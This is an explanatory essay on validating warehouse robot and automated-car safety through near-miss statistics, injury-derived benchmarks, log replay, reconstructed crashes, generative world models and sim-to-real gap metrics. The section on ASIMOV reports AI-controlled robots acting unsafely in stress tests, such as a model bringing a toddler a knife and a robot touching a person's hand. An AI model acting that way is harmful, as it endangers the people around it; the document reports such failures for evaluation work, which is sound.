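Extreme-value statistics deals with events more extreme than most or all of the available data, such as floods higher than any on record. Traffic researchers use it to estimate crash risk from near misses. They choose a threshold, fit a curve to the cases beyond it and extend the curve to the point of collision. Anis and colleagues, whose work Salah and colleagues review, did this with times to collision recorded by automated vehicles in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) applies the approach to whole road corridors.

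The choice of curve rests on a theorem that Balkema, de Haan and Pickands proved in the 1970s. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which events exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. In the warehouse, the excess y is how far inside the 0.3 m threshold a robot comes, so contact means y = 0.3. The probability that an approach within the threshold goes at least y further is

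P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets how quickly closer approaches become rarer. A negative shape ξ makes the far end of the tail thinner than an exponential curve, and a positive ξ makes it thicker. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/σ).

Suppose the robots come within 0.3 m of a person once per 1,000 hours, or 1,000 times per million hours, and the tail is exponential with a scale of 0.05 m. Contact is then 0.3/0.05 = 6 scales beyond the threshold. Since e^(−6) is about 0.0025, the estimate is 2.5 contacts per million hours. With a scale of 0.06 m, contact is five scales beyond the threshold and the estimate rises to 6.7.

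| Scale (m) | Shape | Estimated contacts per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.06 | 0 | 6.7 |
| 0.05 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | +0.1 | 9.1 |

In an exponential tail, the scale equals the average excess, which here is the average amount by which the robots' closest distance falls below 30 cm. A scale of 0.05 m therefore means that the closest distance in these approaches averages 25 cm, and a scale of 0.06 m means that it averages 24 cm. This one-centimetre decrease in the average multiplies the estimated contact rate by 2.7.

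A year's 800 approaches would determine the scale to within about 7 percent, with 95 percent confidence, which gives a range of 1.6 to 3.7 contacts per million hours. This assumes that the tail is exactly exponential. If the developer has to estimate the shape from the same data, the range widens to roughly 1 to 6. Measurement errors add further uncertainty. If the scanner reports every distance 3 centimetres too long, contact happens at a reported distance of 3 centimetres, and the estimate should be 4.5 instead of 2.5.

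An estimate this uncertain can distinguish a fleet that will have a few contacts per million hours from one that will have hundreds, but it can't show that the fleet meets a limit of one injurious contact per million hours. It is more useful for comparisons, provided that the threshold and sensors stay the same. If the scale rose from 0.05 to 0.06 m after a change to the policy, three months of approaches would usually be enough to detect the increase, whereas the robots would probably have touched only one or two people by then.

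The developer can also check part of the curve against logged approaches. The curve predicts about 15 approaches per year to within 0.1 m if the scale is 0.05 m, and about 29 if it is 0.06 m. If the robots log 60, the curve is wrong at close range, where accuracy matters. The developer can check the last 10 centimetres only against actual contacts.

### When near misses fail to predict harm

The extrapolation assumes that contacts are the same kind of event as near misses, only closer. In the warehouse, most approaches within 0.3 m probably end because the scanner detects the person and the separate controller stops the robot. Contact is more likely when the scanner fails to detect the person. Suppose this failure happens once per 100,000 hours with a person in the robot's path, and half of these cases end in contact. That adds 5 contacts per million hours, twice as many as the curve predicts,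 but no near misses to the log.

Distance can also be the wrong measure. A worker who reaches into a shelf that a robot is picking from is always within 0.3 m of it, usually without danger because the arm is moving slowly. The main concern there is that the arm could press a hand against the shelf, and the arm's force and the remaining gap predict that better. A curve fitted to both these routine encounters and close passes in the aisles would describe neither, so the developer should sort near misses by cause before fitting one.

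Some injuries involve no close approach. According to Engadget, sudden braking was the most common cause of the robotaxi test drivers' injuries, which included sprains and whiplash, and the cars often braked for debris that wasn't there. A policy that brakes harder for every doubtful object might improve the recorded distances from obstacles but cause more of these injuries. Similarly, a warehouse robot that stops sharply could throw its load and hit somebody.

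Most contacts may be harmless. At 2.5 contacts per million hours, the fleet meets the operator's limit if one contact in ten injures someone, but exceeds it if one in two does. The developer needs separate evidence of the fraction that cause injury, such as the speeds and forces in past contacts.

### Accident records from outside the fleet

Records of human injuries can suggest dangers that the fleet has not yet encountered. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues used American hospital records to build part of ASIMOV, Google DeepMind's safety benchmark for the AI models that control robots. The records come from the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System, which collects about 500,000 injury reports a year from a sample of roughly 100 hospitals. Each report includes a diagnosis code and a short narrative, such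 as one about a 19-year-old man who grabbed a hot flat iron.

The researchers took 338,265 cases from 2023 and used the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro to write hypothetical scenarios behind them, along with actions that would make an injury more or less likely. In one scenario, a school custodian has just mopped a hallway and students are about to change classes. The model under test must identify leaving without putting up warning signs as undesirable.

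The injuries in these scenarios are real, but Gemini made up the circumstances, so the scenarios are not evidence of how such accidents happen. The evaluation set for this part of the benchmark has 163 human labels for 319 proposed actions, and the training set of 2.3 million actions has no human labels. The researchers also reweighted the types of injury to make the set more diverse, so the benchmark does not show how common each type is. Injury rates per hour can't be calculated even from the original reports, because hospitals don't record how long people spend on activities such as mopping without getting hurt. A robot developer can still use the scenarios as a list of situations to test.

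*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which turns injury reports into text and generated videos. The videos are important because a model can give safe answers in writing and still act dangerously. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave five Claude models six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved safely when they answered in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same scenarios. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so these results do not estimate real-world failure rates. SiliconANGLE reports that DeepMind has released another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, alongside its newest robotics models.

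### The privacy of people in the recordings

Safety records also contain a lot of information about people. Burro's robots capture millions of scenes a day that include the people around them, according to FloralDaily. Understanding AI reports that the startup Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free. The cleaners wore cameras under the brims of their caps, and the company planned to sell the recordings to robotics firms. Unlike a tenant, who can turn down such an offer, a warehouse worker can't easily refuse to be recorded by a robot at work.

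Laser scanners record people as clouds of points, without faces or licence plates, which Salah and colleagues consider an advantage over cameras. This protects privacy only partially, because if one person restocks a particular aisle on the night shift, the time and place identify her. Blurring faces in video may leave engineers unable to tell whether a worker had seen the robot coming. The robot could instead extract each person's posture and head direction and discard the image, keeping full video only when a trigger fires. The operator could then delete that video once the investigation ends.

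Workers will also care who watches the recordings. If managers use them to discipline people for stepping in front of robots, workers are likely to avoid the cameras and stop reporting minor injuries. The operator would then lose some of the data it needs to prevent serious injuries, so it has both safety and ethical reasons to forbid using the recordings for discipline.

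## Building a simulator from field records

The warehouse developer's recordings show what happened under the old policy. To find out what the new policy would have done in the same aisle, the developer has to turn a recording into a scene that responds to the robot's actions.

Engineers have four main ways to build a simulator from field records. They can describe the scene by hand and let a physics engine compute how it moves, or they can replay the recorded movements of everyone except the robot. A third method, neural reconstruction, fits a three-dimensional model to camera and laser data so that a computer can draw the scene from new positions. The fourth uses a generative world model, a network trained largely on video that predicts the next sensor readings.

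| | Inputs | What engineers can vary | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics engine | Shapes, masses, friction, models of motors and sensors | Anything that has a parameter | Soft objects, liquids, people, realistic images |
| Log replay | Recorded paths of people and objects, a map | The robot's policy | When the robot departs from the recording |
| Neural reconstruction | Camera and laser recordings of one place | The robot's path, within limits; added or removed objects | Surfaces that no sensor saw; physical contact |
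| Generative world model | Large video collections, robot recordings with actions | Anything that text or an edited image can describe | Invented objects, faulty contact, long runs |

### How each kind works

A physics engine needs an explicit description of every object. An engineer enters the shape, mass and friction of a box on a shelf, for example, and specifies the properties of the robot's joints and motors. At each time step, often about a millisecond, the engine adds up the forces on every object, including the contact forces that keep touching surfaces from passing through each other, and updates each object's position and velocity. A renderer then draws what the robot's cameras would see. Field records supply the shelf spacing and the mix of goods, and later the measurements used to tune friction and motor strength.

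Each quantity in the simulator has its own number, so an engineer can raise the load from 8 to 12 kilograms without changing anything else. But building the simulator takes a lot of work. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, write that experts can spend months making the rendered images look real, and that soft objects and people are very hard to simulate accurately. They work at Google DeepMind on a competing method, but roboticists who use physics engines report the same difficulties.

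Log replay takes much less work. Engineers restore the recorded scene at a chosen moment, give the new policy control of the robot, and move the people around it along their recorded paths. The situation is real, including details nobody would have thought to model. But in its simplest form, replay gives the policy a list of positions, so it doesn't test whether the cameras would have detected a worker.

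Neural reconstruction can test that. A common technique called 3D Gaussian splatting represents a scene as many small translucent blobs. An optimiser adjusts their positions, sizes, colours and opacity until pictures drawn from the recorded camera positions match the real ones. The computer can then draw the scene from wherever the new policy steers. *RealEngine* (2025) describes a driving simulator that produces fresh camera and laser data at every step. Driving policies scored lower there than when they planned a whole path from a single moment, as one would expect if their small errors accumulate. The developers also staged hazards, such as a stationary vehicle blocking the lane, and the policies avoided the simple and moderate ones.

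If no camera passed the back of a shelf, the reconstruction has no information about it. The reconstruction records how a box looks but not how much it weighs, so a simulated robot cannot push the box realistically unless engineers add a physics engine.

Some companies now sell that combination. SceniX, which joined the AI company World Labs in July 2026, records a real task, including the robot, sensors and objects, and rebuilds it as an interactive scene. Its engineers use different modelling techniques for rigid boxes, hinged parts and cables. They check the scene by sending the same commands to the real and simulated robots and comparing how the objects move. They can then vary lighting, clutter, friction and camera position.

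World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026) reports that policies trained only in such scenes ran on real robots for an hour without intervention, at tasks such as plugging in cables. By the zero-event arithmetic, an hour without a failure rules out only rates above about three failures per hour. The company published a comparison of simulated and real success rates for one task, in which two arms pass a cube between them. It ran each version of the policy 2,000 times in simulation and 100 times on real robots, and the versions ranked in the same order in both.

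World Labs argues that a simulation need not match real success rates exactly if it leads to the same decisions. That is reasonable for choosing between versions, but the warehouse operator's injury limit is an absolute rate, and ranking the versions correctly doesn't show that even the best one meets it.

Engineers train a generative world model on a large collection of videos, then on robot recordings that pair each frame with the action the robot took. Given the current frame and the next action, the model generates the frames that follow, without representing objects explicitly. The policy under test responds to those frames with another action, and the cycle repeats.

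### People who don't react

Replay is accurate only while the robot does what it did in the recording. Suppose a worker pushing a cart follows one metre behind a robot, both moving at 1.5 metres per second. The robot kept going in the recording, but under the new policy it stops for a box on the floor, and about a second later the replayed cart runs into it. A real worker would probably have stopped too, so the collision is a false alarm.

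Replay can also create false confidence by passing a policy that would fail on the real robot. If the recorded worker jumped back because the robot was approaching fast, the replayed worker jumps back even if a new policy makes the robot approach slowly. A real worker might try to cross in front of the slower robot, and the simulation would never show the result.

Engineers therefore replace some of the recorded paths with reactive agents, which are simulated people or vehicles whose movements depend on what the robot does. The simplest agents follow a formula. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the driving benchmark nuPlan, starts each vehicle at its recorded position and speed and then applies the Intelligent Driver Model. In its usual form, this sets a vehicle's acceleration to

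a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

where a is its maximum acceleration, v its speed, v₀ its preferred speed and s the gap to the vehicle ahead. The desired gap s\* grows with speed and with how fast the gap is closing. On an open road the last term is tiny and the vehicle speeds up. When s falls well below s\*, the vehicle brakes hard. These agents reduced false collisions in nuPlan and let scenarios run for longer. Its developers left pedestrians and cyclists on their recorded paths, however, because their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model. In a warehouse, people on foot are the main concern.

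Instead of writing a formula for how road users behave, engineers can train a network on recordings to predict each one's next movement from the positions of everyone nearby. The network then controls these learned agents step by step in the simulator. *SimNet* (2021), an early example, tested the agents' reactions by placing a stationary car in front of a moving one and counting collisions. It also measured realism as the distance between simulated and recorded positions when the robot car repeats its recorded path. Replaying the recording scores perfectly on this measure, even though a replayed car never brakes for a new obstacle.

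A developer can choose agents that match recordings closely but react badly. An agent trained to imitate recordings has little to imitate when the robot does something that no recording contains. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023) requires agents to respond to anything the automated car might do, but scores them by how probable they make the recorded behaviour. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) measured realism and reactions separately. When the automated car departed from the recording, replay produced many collisions and learned agents far fewer. But the more realistic agents did not always react better. For example, the model MTR matched recorded movements less closely than the model CTG but had fewer collisions.

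Replay can still be sensible for training. *DriveMLP* (2026) uses a human driver's recorded path as the reference for its reward, which makes sense only if the surrounding traffic behaves as it did around that driver. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) found that reactive agents generally led to slightly fewer collisions than replay, for example in 2.10 percent of runs rather than 2.24 percent. That advantage faded when the vehicle replanned most often, and an equal mix of reactive and replayed agents gave the most robust results. Reactions matter more in a safety test, because its result is a claim about what people would have done.

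### What would have followed each takeover

Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators on board, plus 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel up to September 2020. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) used simulation to work out what the software would have done in each takeover if the operator had not taken over.

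They gave the simulated car the position, speed and acceleration it had at the takeover, fed its software the recorded sensor data and computed where it would have gone. They ran the software version the car had been using at the time, because newer versions already incorporated lessons from these events. In the first pass, other road users followed their recorded paths. If the simulated car overlapped with one of them, a second pass replaced that road user's path with a modelled reaction.

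In a hypothetical example from the paper, a car slows for a pedestrian near a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again. In simulation the car keeps slowing, so the vehicle behind, if replayed as recorded, drives into it. Waymo's model instead has the following driver brake or swerve after a response time, within human limits. Engineers calibrated such models on real crashes and near-crashes, with separate models for trucks, pedestrians and cyclists.

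More than 99.9 percent of takeovers led to no contact in simulation. Including contacts that actually happened, there were 47 events, 18 actual and 29 simulated. In two of the 29, the car had actually touched something, but the simulation predicted a somewhat worse impact if the operator had not taken over. Eight of the 47 were severe enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, and all eight involved a violation or error by another driver. Waymo expected none of the 47 to cause severe or life-threatening injuries.

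The simulations also revealed collisions between crossing or turning vehicles, which were almost absent from the real record. Of 15 such collisions, 14 happened only in simulation, because on the road an operator had taken over in time. By contrast, 14 of the 16 rear-end collisions really happened, presumably because an operator can do little about a car approaching from behind. Including simulated contacts raises the rate from about 3 per million miles to nearly 8.

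That total depends on how people would have reacted. The model produced one fixed response to each situation, but real drivers vary in alertness. In the one head-on case, a car was travelling on the wrong side of the road at night. The researchers assumed its driver was impaired or exhausted and would have carried on, so in the simulation the car hit the Waymo car, which had stopped, at 29 miles per hour. A driver who became alert in time might have avoided the collision.

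The method may also have counted too few contacts. The researchers modelled a reaction only where the first pass showed an overlap, so the second pass could remove contacts but not add any. If another driver swerved because of what the operator did, the replay would keep that swerve even if the simulated car gave no reason for it, and could miss a collision. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some events without simulated contact might have been real collisions if the other person had been distracted.

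*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) also treats human reactions as critical to these results. The car's own behaviour is easier to check. For instance, Waymo uses a closed course to confirm that the simulated car brakes as hard as the real one.

### Replaying fatal crashes with Waymo's software

Takeovers cover only the dangerous moments that Waymo's own cars encountered, and none of those was expected to be fatal. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) instead started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and obtained records for 92. They excluded crashes on roads that had changed, on unmapped routes or where the speed limit was above 45 miles per hour, as well as crashes involving vehicles unlike Waymo's, which left 72.

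Waymo's software could take the place of either driver in some of these crashes, so the 72 crashes yielded 91 simulations. The software replaced the initiator, whose unexpected action began the sequence, in 52 simulations and the responder, who had to deal with that action, in the other 39. An outside engineering firm, whose staff did not know the client or the purpose of the work, reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs, witness statements and vehicle data recorders where these existed.

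Swapping only the driver would have made some crashes disappear because of timing alone. If the original driver had been speeding, a car that kept to the limit would reach the intersection later, after the other vehicle had gone. The researchers therefore shifted the Waymo car's timing so that the two vehicles would collide if neither reacted. They started it far enough back that the other vehicle was beyond the range of its sensors. The other vehicle continued without braking or swerving, even if its real driver had tried to avoid the crash. The researchers ran every simulation five times and kept the worst outcome.

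The software avoided all 52 crashes in which it took the initiator's role. In the responder's role, it avoided 32 of 39 crashes, made four less severe and left three unchanged. In those three, another vehicle hit it from behind. The four milder crashes all involved a vehicle turning left across its path. The estimated risk of serious injury fell from 11 to 0.7 percent in the best of these four cases and from 48 to 37 percent in the worst. According to Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021), 20 of the 91 simulations involved a pedestrian or cyclist, and the software avoided a collision in all 20.

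The perfect score as initiator is limited evidence because the simulations were based on human crashes. Waymo's software did not repeat the mistakes of the human initiators, who had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned in front of traffic. But the simulations could not expose mistakes that only a machine would make, a limit that Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge.

The responder results are more informative. In 20 of the 32 avoided crashes, the software needed no hard braking or sharp steering, so modest errors in the reconstruction would probably not have changed the outcome. Other crashes were avoided by small margins, and the five repetitions did not vary the speeds or positions. The unresponsive driver made the test harder than reality, but other assumptions probably made it easier. The simulated sensors performed at their average level, and the records lacked most of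 the surrounding traffic, which might have blocked the view.

The people in these crashes had failed to avoid them, so outperforming them is a weak test. Waymo later used the avoidable responder cases to compare its software with NIEON, a model of an attentive human driver. NIEON starts from whatever situation Waymo's software has driven into, so the comparison covers only emergency responses.

### Generated roads

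A reconstructed crash can only show what has already happened. In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a generative simulator for situations its cars have never encountered. It is based on Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images.

Engineers can change the car's actions in the simulation, for example to see what would have happened if it had gone ahead instead of yielding. They can also rearrange the road layout, traffic lights and other road users, or describe a change of weather or a whole scene in words. The model can convert an ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded there. Waymo says the simulation stays realistic on routes far from the original drive, where Gaussian splats do not.

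Waymo's demonstrations include a tornado, a flooded street, an elephant and a truck blocking the road. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* points out that the company published no benchmark results or independent evaluation with them. The generated laser data call for particular caution. Many videos show elephants, but Waymo's cars have presumably never scanned one, so its engineers have no real scan to compare with the generated one. They could compare generated and real scans of ordinary traffic, but this would not show that the unusual scenes are right.

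### Testing robot arms in generated video

Google DeepMind compared a generative simulator of robot arms with reality. Choromanski and colleagues further trained the company's video generator, Veo 2, on robot recordings so that it could predict images from a starting picture and a sequence of arm positions. The robot, ALOHA 2, has two arms and four cameras. The researchers tiled the four camera views into one picture and generated them together.

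In each run, the policy receives the first picture and an instruction, such as to put the grapes into a box, and chooses about a second of movement. Veo generates video of that movement, the policy responds to the video, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. People then judge whether the robot succeeded.

The researchers compared eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, in simulation and on real robots. Veo ranked the versions accurately. The success rates it predicted correlated strongly with the real ones but were too low. The researchers also edited the starting pictures to add coloured cloths, soft toys and unfamiliar objects to pick up, and built the same scenes for real. For the best policy, Veo correctly predicted that soft toys would harm performance least and unfamiliar objects most. The correlation between predicted and real results for these changes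 was 0.86, though based on only a handful of conditions. The videos also suggested why unfamiliar objects caused problems, since a policy told to pick up a pink brush reached for a familiar banana. The work as a whole draws on more than 1,600 real trials.

The safety tests rest on much less evidence. The researchers generated scenes with a hazard that a robot could recognise only by combining the picture with the instruction. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop when told to, even though scissors were lying on the keyboard. When the researchers rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

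These examples show that generated video can reveal a real danger. The researchers gave no count of false predictions or of real dangers that the video missed, so the method's accuracy for safety is unknown. Its ability to rank policies does not establish that accuracy, because in ManiGuard, close agreement on task success did not extend to safety violations.

Generated video can also be physically wrong. In one of the Veo runs, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another. Choromanski and colleagues say that contact with small objects remains a weakness, and they aim to generate runs of a minute or more. Such errors can make a robot look more or less safe than it is. It might look safer because an invented obstacle stops it before it reaches a person, or because a hand fades from the picture as the gripper closes, hiding an injury. Reviewers can discard runs with obvious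 glitches, but they may not notice a box that slides slightly too far.

Video also doesn't record force. A viewer can see the gripper touch the hand in the red-block scene but can't tell whether the contact would leave a bruise.

### Choosing a simulator for the warehouse

Replay is the natural choice for the 12 close approaches in which the new policy would have braked late, because the situations are real and only the next second matters. Suppose a robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second, can brake at 2 metres per second squared, and is 0.8 metres from a motionless worker when the old policy starts to brake. Under the old policy, the robot stops 24 centimetres from the worker. If the new policy brakes 0.3 seconds later, the robot hits the worker at about 0.9 metres per second, roughly 0.6 seconds after the old policy would have started braking.

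A worker who starts to move after 0.3 seconds might escape a robot that will hit one who takes 0.8 seconds. The developer should run each case with a worker who doesn't react and with a range of plausible reaction times. If the robot hits the worker under the new policy only when the worker doesn't react, the policy's safety depends on people getting out of the way. An operator may reasonably refuse to accept that, even if most workers would move in time.

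Engineers can use a physics engine to test whether the arm could crush a hand against a shelf, calculating the force for different grips, speeds and gaps. They would first have to measure the stiffness of the arm and shelf, and check the predicted force by pressing the real arm against an instrumented dummy hand.

If the developer is worried that the cameras might miss someone kneeling beside a pallet, it needs realistic sensor data more than accurate contact physics. It can reconstruct its own aisles, insert people in different postures and clothing, and keep the simulated robot close to routes that the real robot's cameras have recorded. The inserted people must also produce realistic laser scanner readings, because the separate controller relies on those readings to stop the robot.

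A generative model is most useful for situations missing from the records, such as a burst sack of flour or a visitor's child running down the aisle. If a generated video shows the robot acting unsafely, the developer can use it to design a physical test with props and dummies. A hundred videos of safe behavior would be much weaker evidence, because the model might have left out the detail that would have caused an accident.

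## Measuring the gap and how it misleads safety tests

Before the warehouse developer relies on any of these simulators, it needs to know how often a simulated result would hold on the real robot. The most direct way to find out is a paired test, in which engineers run the same situation in simulation and on the real robot and compare the outcomes. This shows how often the simulation gives false confidence, which can get somebody hurt, and how often it raises false alarms, which waste engineers' time and may lead them to reject a good policy.

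Engineers can't stage a paired test for every dangerous situation, so they also compare simulation and reality on things that are easier to measure, such as camera images, braking distances or the ranking of several policies. These comparisons help find faults in a simulator, but simulated and real tests that agree closely on these measures often still differ on whether the robot is safe.

### The parts of the gap

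Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, divide a driving test into six parts, each of which can be real or simulated. The same division works for a warehouse robot:

| Part | A possible mismatch in the warehouse | A way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | The real floor slopes towards a drain | Survey the floor and compare heights |
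| Other actors | Simulated workers always give way | Compare walking speeds and closest distances |
| Sensing | Shrink-wrap scatters the real laser beam | Compare how often each scanner detects the same object |
| Localization | The simulator gives the policy its exact position | Compare errors in the robot's estimate of its position |
| Actuation and dynamics | A full load lengthens the real stopping distance | Send the same commands to both and compare the motion |
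| Computing and timing | The robot's own computer is slower than the developer's | Time the delay from camera image to motor command |

A test can mix real and simulated parts. For instance, a real robot could drive through an empty hall while its computer receives simulated laser readings of people. This would test the real brakes and delays, but not the real scanner, without putting anyone at risk.

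Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 peer-reviewed studies, published since 2018, that measured the sim-to-real gap in driving tests or tried to narrow it. Sensing was the main subject of 84 studies and the driving scenario of 51. Localization was among the targets of seven studies but was not the main subject of any. This neglect could matter in a warehouse, where a position error of 10 centimetres uses up a third of a 30-centimetre clearance.

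### From similar images to the same verdict

Engineers can compare simulation with reality at several levels. They can check how closely rendered images resemble camera images, or whether a detector finds the same people in both. They can compare the robot's path, often by averaging the distance between its simulated and real positions at matching times. They can also test the mechanical model with separate measurements of acceleration, braking and steering. For a safety test, the most important comparison is between outcomes, including contacts, times to collision and pass or fail verdicts.

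Agreement between simulation and reality at one level doesn't guarantee agreement at the next. Suppose a simulated robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second brakes at 2 metres per second squared and stops 10 centimetres from a dummy. The simulated images and brakes match the real ones exactly, but the real computer takes 0.1 seconds longer to respond. The real robot therefore travels another 15 centimetres before braking and hits the dummy at about 0.45 metres per second. If the simulated robot had stopped a metre away, the same delay would not have changed the test result.

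*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared a 1:16-scale car with a simulated copy on an 11-metre track. Three kinds of neural network steered the car by camera, and the simulated camera matched the real one's height, field of view and frame rate. Over 50 laps, the distributions of steering commands were statistically indistinguishable, but the car's position within the lane differed. The real car made sharper and more frequent corrections, perhaps because of noisier images and the delay between a command and the wheels' response. Engineers who compared only the steering commands would have concluded that the simulation was accurate.

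Few studies measure the gap at more than one level. Lambertenghi and colleagues sorted the main measures into four families:

| Family of measures | Studies using it, out of 235 |
|---|---|
| Sensor readings and perception | 107 |
| Driving behaviour and paths | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics and actuation | 37 |
| Safety outcomes | 34 |

Only 61 of the studies used more than one family, nine used at least three, and three used all four. Only eight reported a pass, failure or disengagement rate. A study that measures several levels may not show that an error at one level causes an error at another, and the review could not determine how many studies traced that connection. The review also left out companies' unpublished validation work, which may be more thorough.

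Better images may not change a robot's behaviour, so Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend introducing one discrepancy at a time and recording whether it changes the pass-or-fail result. The warehouse developer could add delays of 50, 100 and 150 milliseconds to its simulator and count how many passes turn into failures. If many do at 50 milliseconds, measuring the real delay is more urgent than improving the images.

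### Rankings and failure rates

During development, engineers mostly need to know which of several policies is best. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, built a set of simulated test scenes called SIMPLER for this purpose. The scenes imitate two real robot-arm set-ups, with photographs of the real background behind the simulated robot and objects. The researchers wanted the simulation to rank policies in the same order as reality, not to reproduce real success rates exactly.

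The usual measure of agreement is Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, which equals 1 when the policies' simulated and real success rates lie exactly on a rising straight line. Li and colleagues point out that r can be low even if the simulator ranks every policy correctly, because the relationship between the two rates may be curved. The value of r also depends on how much success rates differ between policies. If all the policies succeed about equally often, a little noise in the real tests can change r drastically.

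Spearman's coefficient, ρ, uses only the policies' ranks, so it treats a swap between two nearly equal policies like a swap between a good and a bad one. Li and colleagues therefore introduced the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). When the simulator ranks two policies in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real success rates. MMRV averages each policy's largest violation across all policies, so zero is best.

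Suppose three policies have real success rates of 90, 88 and 60 percent. If the simulator swaps the first two in its ranking, each has a violation of 0.02 and the third has none, so MMRV is about 0.013. If it swaps the last two, each has a violation of 0.28 and MMRV is about 0.19. Spearman's ρ is 0.5 in both cases.

For six policies on tasks with Google's robot, SIMPLER achieved an average r of 0.924 and an MMRV of 0.056. It predicted real performance much better than the common shortcut of scoring a policy by how closely it reproduces recorded actions, which gave an r of 0.308.

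The experiments also showed that making one part of a simulation more realistic can make the whole less accurate. In a drawer-opening test with three policies, simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 20 percentage points when only the photographic background was used. The difference grew to 25 points when the researchers also gave the drawer a realistic surface, then fell to 14 when they matched the robot's appearance as well. They suspect that inconsistencies between parts of the picture disrupted the policies. The best version ranked these policies well but was too inaccurate to estimate how often a robot would fail.

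Later tests of SIMPLER were less favourable. *AutoEval* (2025), which describes a system that automatically runs trials on real arms, reports that SIMPLER agreed less well with human-run trials than the automated trials did. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with real robots, using five newer policies and nine tabletop tasks. The average rank correlation was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM.

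This doesn't contradict the original result, because the tasks were different. The earlier set of policies also included one from the very start of training, which is easy to rank last. With only five policies, a simulator that ordered them at random would reach a ρ of 0.7 or more about 12 percent of the time in a single comparison. The researchers ran just five real trials for each combination of policy, task and type of change, so the real ranking was uncertain too.

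Agreement between simulation and reality also depended on what the researchers changed. VLA-Arena ranked the policies in the same order as the real tests when they reworded the instructions, but its ranking did not correlate with the real one when they altered the lighting and image quality. Unfamiliar objects reduced success most in reality, while moving the objects around reduced it most in VLA-Arena, so an engineer who trusted the simulator would have worked on the wrong weakness first.

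Like Veo, other generative world models can rank policies well but misjudge how often they succeed. *PrimeSim* (2026) compared world models with the physics simulator LIBERO on eight policies. A fine-tuned public video model produced success rates that had a correlation of 0.91 with LIBERO's, but it underestimated the three best policies by 12 to 18 percentage points. PrimeSim's own model was within 7 points of LIBERO for every policy.

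*DreamTrue* (2026) found errors in the more dangerous direction. The world models it used for comparison often showed a failed grasp as a success, so they overrated weak policies. A straight line fitted to their results predicts a success rate of about 9 percent for a policy that never succeeds. *DreamTrue*'s own model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points. Like *PrimeSim*, the study compared world models with another simulator, so neither paper shows how large the errors would be against real robots.

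An average can also hide errors that cancel out. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which tests surgical robot policies in generated video, reports the mean bias error (the average of simulated minus real success rates). A similar average for *DreamTrue*'s model was only 0.4 points because its overestimates and underestimates almost balanced.

Some comparisons do use real robots. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 with real success rates, based on 20 real runs per policy. With so few runs, a measured success rate of 50 percent is uncertain by about 20 points either way. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies with 90 sessions each. However, its world model received each policy's actions in advance, so the policies never reacted to the generated images. The test therefore wasn't closed-loop and could not show whether errors would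 build up through a policy's reactions.

A simulator that ranks policies correctly can rank them wrongly after a change to its settings. Video models generate each image in a series of refinement steps, and fewer steps make them faster. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some models reversed the real ranking of two policies when the researchers reduced the number of steps to two. A developer that validates a slow version of a simulator and then runs a faster one for a large test campaign would need to validate the faster version too.

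For safety, the kind of failure matters as well as the number. *WorldFailBench* (2026) counted planning and execution failures separately for five policies on a simulated benchmark. Seven world models misestimated the frequencies of these failures by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. The model that agreed best with the benchmark on overall success agreed less well on each type of failure. ManiGuard's near-zero correlation for safety violations may be another example of this problem.

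If three warehouse policies really injure 10, 20 and 40 people per million hours and the simulator predicts 1, 2 and 4, it ranks them perfectly, with r and ρ both at 1 and MMRV at zero. But if the operator's limit is one injury per million hours, the safest policy would pass in simulation even though its real injury rate is ten times the limit.

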